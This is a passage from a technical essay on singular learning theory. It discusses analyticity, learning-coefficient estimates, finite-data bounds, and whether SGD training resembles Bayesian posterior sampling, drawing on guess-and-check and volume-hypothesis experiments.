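Skalse raises the problem of analyticity in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, but thinks it matters mainly when combined with the limit of infinite data, because an analytic function can closely approximate a ReLU unit. One such function is (1/100)·log(1 + e^(100x)). For standard normal x, half the mean squared difference between this function and a ReLU unit is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a learner would need roughly eight million examples to detect the difference. With more data, a theorem about the analytic version may no longer describe the ReLU unit.

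He is particularly sceptical of the claim that the posterior concentrates where valleys of low loss cross. A comparison of two losses on the square from earlier shows why this depends on analyticity:

| Loss | Low-loss area at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Share of that area with \|x\| and \|y\| below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x²y² | 0.0041 | 55% |
| the smaller of x² and y² | 0.0008 | 10% |

Both losses are zero on the same cross and have λ = 1/2. The valleys of x²y² widen towards the crossing, so the share of the volume near it approaches 100% as ε goes to zero. The valleys of the other loss have constant width, so the share stays at 10%. That loss is not analytic, but its volume still follows a power law. A non-analytic loss can therefore still have a learning coefficient, though its volume may not concentrate at crossings.

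A ReLU network's weights and data determine which of these cases it resembles. Where a ReLU unit is active, its output is a product of weights, as in x²y². Muta and Imaizumi compared LLC estimates with Hessian eigenvalues in small networks that output zero. With GELU, a smooth activation function, twice the LLC estimate was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, as their theorem suggests. The ReLU results did not clearly support this bound.

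Skalse also argues that the puzzle is why neural networks generalise from relatively few examples, since classical theory already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved learner will predict well given enough data. Singular learning theory adds a rate, the λ/n law, but this explains good performance with a small data set only if the law already holds at that size, which is disputed.

### Temperature as a resolution setting

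Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, accept that LLC estimates are insensitive to fine detail and try to specify what they measure instead. They represent the probabilities of the next tokens, given the preceding ones, as a linear map, which they decompose into patterns called modes, ordered by singular value. In one mode from a large collection of text, a closing bracket follows contexts such as "(ii" and "(v". Dropping the modes below a cut-off gives a simpler effective distribution that keeps the dominant patterns.

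They then compare two SGLD chains that start from the same weights and use the same random noise. One uses gradients from the true distribution and the other uses gradients from the effective one. Suppose that the two population gradients never differ by more than A, and that the gradient changes by at most M times the distance between two sets of weights. With a constant step size and large batches, the distance between the chains then stays, with high probability, below approximately

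A / (γ/(nβ) − M)

For γ = 100, M = 0.5 and A = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 at nβ = 100 and about 0.001 at nβ = 10. Lowering nβ makes the sampler less sensitive to the small modes, which is why Chen and Murfet compare the inverse temperature to a resolution dial. They also use this result to explain how an estimate can be reliable at weights that do not exactly minimise the population loss.

The theorem requires nβM to be smaller than γ, which is a severe restriction. M is at least as large as every curvature in the region, so γ, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, must exceed nβ times the curvature in every direction. At a quadratic minimum, each direction would then contribute less than 1/4 to the estimate instead of 1/2. For the ResNet18 settings of Lau and colleagues, M would have to be below about 0.0002.

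Chen and Murfet also assume without proof that the small modes barely affect the gradient. They argue that a network has limited capacity to memorise rare patterns and cannot easily learn fine distinctions before coarse ones. They acknowledge that the proof may need large batches, whereas SGLD normally uses small ones.

A reader of Vaintrob's later post suggested that this paper addresses the effect he describes. Vaintrob replied that the paper is interesting but does not answer his objection, because it simplifies the data and then still studies the geometry of the resulting loss. Dropping small modes can replace a nearly singular loss with an exactly singular one, as dropping δw² does. If the singular values follow a power law, there may be no natural cut-off.

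### A bound for finite data

The work of Muta and Imaizumi offers another way to avoid the limit. From their result on covering numbers, they derive a bound on the population loss that holds at any sample size and for any training method. Near a global minimum w₀, with high probability,

population loss ≤ training loss + 96·√(2λ(w₀)LB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here δ is the radius of the neighbourhood, B is the largest possible loss on one example, and L and C depend on the model. The margin η can be any positive number, but a smaller η lowers the guaranteed probability. The number of parameters does not appear explicitly, so the bound could in principle be useful for a very large network with a small λ.

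The bound's values are far from practical. With λ = 1,000 and L = B = 1, the second term is about 19 at n = 50,000, although no loss can exceed 1. It falls below 0.1 only at about 1.8 billion examples. The term Cδ² does not shrink with more data in a fixed neighbourhood, and L and C may grow with network size. The proof also assumes an analytic loss, a model that can reach the lowest possible loss, and trained weights close to a global minimum. It does not require unlimited data or Bayesian prediction, but it still relies on the exact λ of a minimum, which a tiny change to the loss can alter.

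## Whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning

Training produces a single setting of the weights, whereas singular learning theory describes a posterior over all settings. A single network cannot be as accurate as an average over the posterior, but it could resemble one random draw from it. Training would then usually end in regions where the free energy formula gives low values. Levine considers it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions this way.

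### When gradient noise acts like heat

In Langevin dynamics, which the sampler SGLD approximates, the weights move downhill on the loss while receiving small random kicks that are equally strong in every direction and at every point. After enough time, the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where the temperature T depends on the strength of the kicks. If L is the training loss and T is 1/n, this distribution is the posterior for a flat prior.

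Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is also noisy, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if this noise had the same strength everywhere and in all directions. The temperature would then be ηc/(2B), where η is the step size, B is the number of examples in a batch and c is the variance of a single example's gradient in each direction. For η = 0.1, B = 32 and c = 1, SGD would sample a posterior in which the whole data set counts as only 640 examples.

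*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) notes that SGD with a constant step size first approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of its positions around the optimum approximates the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, object that this kind of analysis requires a quadratic minimum, so it doesn't cover degenerate minima.

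### Noise that depends on position and direction

The gradient noise in SGD varies with position and direction. In a regular model that contains the truth, the covariance of the per-example noise at the optimum equals the Hessian, so a direction with curvature h has noise of variance h. The weights under SGD then have variance of about η/(2B) in every direction, whereas the posterior variance is 1/(nh), which is larger in shallow directions. On average, SGD raises the loss by η/(4B) times the trace of the Hessian, while Langevin dynamics would raise it by λT.

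The noise can also vanish. If a network trained on squared error fits every example exactly, the loss gradient on each example is zero, so SGD stops at the first such point it reaches and never spreads along the set of optimal parameters.

A model with two weights, f(x) = abx, shows how far SGD can depart from the posterior. Let the inputs be 1 or −1, and let the labels be x plus noise of variance one. As with the single ReLU unit earlier, the optimal set is the curve ab = 1, with an LLC of 1/2 throughout. With a flat prior, the posterior gives equal probability to equal ranges of log a. If g is the average of (abx − y)x over a batch, one step of SGD replaces a by a − ηgb and b by b − ηga. Hence

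a² − b² ← (1 − η²g²)(a² − b²)

Each noisy step brings the two weights closer in size. With η = 0.1 and B = 10, the difference a² − b² halves in about 600 steps, so SGD drifts along the curve towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the curvature is lowest. The LLC is the same everywhere on the curve, so it cannot explain this drift.

If the true function is zero, the same rule moves both weights towards zero, where the two lines of the optimal set cross. A commenter on the essay *My impression of singular learning theory* saw no mechanism that would attract SGD to such crossings. Label noise is such a mechanism here, but it acts through curvature rather than the learning coefficient. Without label noise, SGD can stop anywhere on either line.

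Even with ideal thermal noise, exploring the loss landscape takes time. The time to cross a barrier in the loss typically grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. At the temperature of 1/640 from the earlier example, a barrier of 0.05 multiplies the crossing time by about 10¹⁴. Training normally ends long before that, so where a network ends up can depend on which region it enters first. In the toy model of superposition, for instance, the posterior's clearest transition did not occur in any training run.

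### A comparison of a million trained networks

SGD could still favour functions with high posterior probability, even if it does not sample the weights from the posterior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units each, or about 1.9 million parameters. The network learned to distinguish even from odd digits using 10,000 MNIST images. Training stopped as soon as a pass through the data left no training errors.

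They trained the network a million times from random starting weights and recorded how it labelled 100 test images each time. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings counted as one function. They then drew a million functions from an approximate posterior and compared how often each function appeared in the two samples.

The same few tens of functions, out of about 10³⁰, made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For these functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. Altogether, the functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD probability and 99.96% of the posterior probability.

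Mingard and colleagues suggest an explanation that requires neither thermal noise nor long exploration. If some functions occupy a volume of weights many orders of magnitude larger than others, training from a random start is likely to reach one of them first. This suggests that the agreement should weaken when the volumes differ less, as they do when some labels are random. The results for three data sets fit this expectation:

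| Data | Training examples | Average test error after training | Average test error under the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomised | 10,000 | 13.4% | 5.80% |
| Measurements of the ionosphere | 301 | 4.59% | 5.41% |

With randomised labels, the functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability, but for only 24.3% of the probability after training. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step sizes, the error rose from 1.13% for batches of 32 to 2.67% for batches of 512. The posterior does not depend on batch size, so it cannot explain this difference.

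The posterior in these experiments was also an approximation, a Gaussian process that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In that limit, the width grows while the data stay fixed, whereas λ describes a fixed network as the amount of data grows. The agreement therefore does not show that training prefers regions with a low λ. Mingard and colleagues also cite work by Wenzel and colleagues, who approximated the posterior of finite networks by Monte Carlo sampling and found larger differences in generalisation.

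### Networks found by guessing

The most direct way to sample a posterior is to draw random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. This gives an exact posterior sample if the likelihood is one for a perfect fit and zero otherwise. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues used this method, called guess and check, on small tasks. Guessed networks generalised about as well as trained ones at similar values of a normalised training loss. The researchers proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that do not.

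Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that this similarity depended on the starting weights. They repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. They collected 2,000 networks with each method. With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guessing did not improve.

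Large starting weights produce large outputs. Once the network classifies all the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny, so SGD almost stops, even if some images are barely on the right side of the boundary between the classes. Smaller starting weights let training continue and move the boundary further from the images. They don't improve guessing, because rescaling a ReLU layer without biases leaves the classification unchanged.

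Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Extra width helped SGD but had little effect on guessed networks, so they attribute the benefit to SGD. Extra depth lowered the accuracy of both, which suggests that the architecture is the cause. They conclude that in these tasks the functions that generalise best occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

Guessing becomes impractical for larger data sets. If networks labelled images at random, one in 65,536 would fit 16 images in two classes, but only about one in 10⁶⁰⁰ would fit 600 images in ten classes. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) avoided this problem by using the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

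The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and accepts each change with probability

min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′))

where A′ and Q′ are the accuracies after the change. It therefore favours combinations of accuracies that are rare according to its current estimate. After each step, it raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes further visits less likely. As the walk comes to visit all combinations about equally often, the algorithm makes smaller and smaller corrections, until the estimates are accurate up to a common factor.

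Pakman and colleagues applied this to three networks with 75,958 to 151,862 weights, each equal to 1 or −1. They used 30, 300 or 600 training images of digits or clothing. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used larger data sets. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, most of the volume with low training loss generalised at least as well as carefully tuned SGD.

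Some narrowing of the gap is expected, because the predictions of two learners that both fit the data can differ less as the data grow. Even 600 images is a small training set. Weights restricted to two values also have no continuous volume and therefore no learning coefficient. The results suggest that volume matters more with larger data sets, but they do not show that training selects regions with a low λ.

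### Diffusion near degenerate points

Hennick and De Baerdemacker study SGD near degenerate minima directly. They model the later part of training as diffusion through a porous material. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the starting point grows like the square root of time t. They propose that near a degenerate point it instead grows like

t^(d_s/(2λ))

where d_s, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly SGD reaches new volume. In a region where λ is roughly constant, they derive a steady state proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s). Here ξ is the length scale at which the researcher measures the motion. The steady state is a posterior whose temperature depends on λ. The derivation assumes large batches and that training settles into an approximate steady state.

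They report that the growth law fits the movement of small language models and image classifiers, with an R² of at least 0.98. However, they calculate d_s from the observed movement and the estimated λ, so a good fit confirms a power law but not that λ determines its exponent. The theory also predicts that d_s is at most λ, but when d_s is calculated this way, the prediction only means that the distance grows no faster than the square root of time. For ResNet18 the exponent was 0.004, so doubling the training time would increase the distance by about 0.3%, which is too little for the network to be exploring a posterior.

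In another experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with SGLD more directly. They trained many small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After correction with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions almost agreed, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.009. They chose ξ by comparing the theory's predictions with the observed SGD distribution, so the agreement partly results from fitting. For any ξ below one, the formula also gives slower diffusion where λ is low, although they describe it as faster there.

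Training also passes close to saddles, where the LLC is not defined. Some parameters near a saddle have lower loss than the saddle itself, so the volume of parameters below a given loss does not shrink to zero as that loss approaches the saddle's. Levine suggests measuring the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and asks whether the exponent that describes how this volume shrinks with ε rises as training moves from one saddle to the next.

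Gradient descent and Bayesian learning can be compared by when they learn each direction in a deep linear network. With two weight matrices and suitably balanced small starting weights, gradient descent learns a direction of strength s according to da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ, where a is the strength learned so far and τ sets the time scale. Starting from a = 0.001, it reaches half of s after 3.5τ if s = 1 and after 23τ if s = 0.1. A Bayesian learner with unit noise starts to use a direction once the total reduction in loss, about ns²/2 for n data points, exceeds a penalty proportional to log n, so it needs more than a hundred times as much data for the weaker direction. Both processes learn strong directions first, but gradient descent takes only about seven times as long to learn the weaker one.

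### Simplicity bias without algebraic geometry

Joar Skalse, who helped compare SGD with the posterior in 2020, prefers an explanation that does not use singularities. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he argues that simple functions occupy exponentially more of parameter space than complex ones. Random weights produce a function f with probability roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its Kolmogorov complexity, so a function that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely. If SGD resembles random sampling from the weights that fit the data, it will usually find a simple function.

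Part of this claim follows from information theory. If random weights produce f with probability p, then −log₂ p bits are enough to specify f once the architecture is known. K(f) is therefore at most −log₂ p plus a constant that depends on the architecture, so an architecture with a short description cannot give a very complex function a high probability. But as one of Skalse's commenters points out, the same bound holds for polynomial models, and it also allows simple functions to be improbable, so it does not explain why neural networks do better than other models.

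Skalse argues that changing the architecture usually affects generalisation more than changing the optimiser does, and experiments with random networks also indicate that the architecture matters. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the guess-and-check result of Chiang and colleagues still holds with squared error instead of cross-entropy, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. On this view, random networks generalise because their parametrisation makes simple functions common.

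Both accounts depend on volume, and a guess-and-check argument connects them. If each guess produces the true function with probability p, the expected number of guesses before some network fits the data is at most 1/p. The learner is then effectively choosing among about 1/p functions, and classical theory gives an error of order log(1/p)/n. Pakman and colleagues find this argument in work by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues. In a singular model, one can count a guess as correct if its loss is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The volume law then gives p ≈ n^(−λ) and an error of order (λ log n)/n, which exceeds Watanabe's λ/n by a factor of log n. For λ = 50 and n = 50,000, these expressions equal about 0.011 and 0.001.

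### Where the two accounts differ

*My impression of singular learning theory* describes a discrete version of the theory, in which a function's complexity is minus the logarithm of the share of parameter settings that produce it. The author asks what the continuous theory adds, and one commenter answers with the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x. The parameter settings (0, 0) and (0, 1) both produce the zero function, so counting the settings that produce each function does not distinguish them. Singular learning theory favours the neighbourhood of (0, 0), where the two lines of the optimal set cross.

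The difference could matter if training stops slightly short of the optimum. An error of 0.01 in each weight changes the slope by about 0.01 at (0, 1), but by only 0.0001 at (0, 0). The author replies that counting at finite precision also gives the neighbourhood of (0, 0) more weight. The author also doubts that anyone needs to know more than which function is likely. Networks generalise well even with low-precision numbers, which suggests to the author that the continuous limit is not essential.

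A more practical test would vary the amount of data. If each function occupies a fixed volume, the odds between two functions that both fit the data perfectly do not change as more data arrive. The free energy formula instead implies that the odds between two equally good regions with different λ grow as a power of n. Researchers could sample networks at several dataset sizes and check which pattern the odds follow.

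Both accounts need SGD to favour large volumes, so Peleg and Hein's results count against both for very small data sets. Skalse does not think the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning is a significant problem, because he thinks experiments show that the two are quite similar. Vaintrob thinks the difference matters more than many people realise, and points out that networks sometimes memorise modular addition even though they can learn a general solution. A commenter replied that the posterior also gives the memorising solution some probability, so what matters is whether training finds that solution more often than its posterior probability implies. Guess and check cannot estimate that probability for a thousand training sums, but a method like Wang–Landau sampling might.
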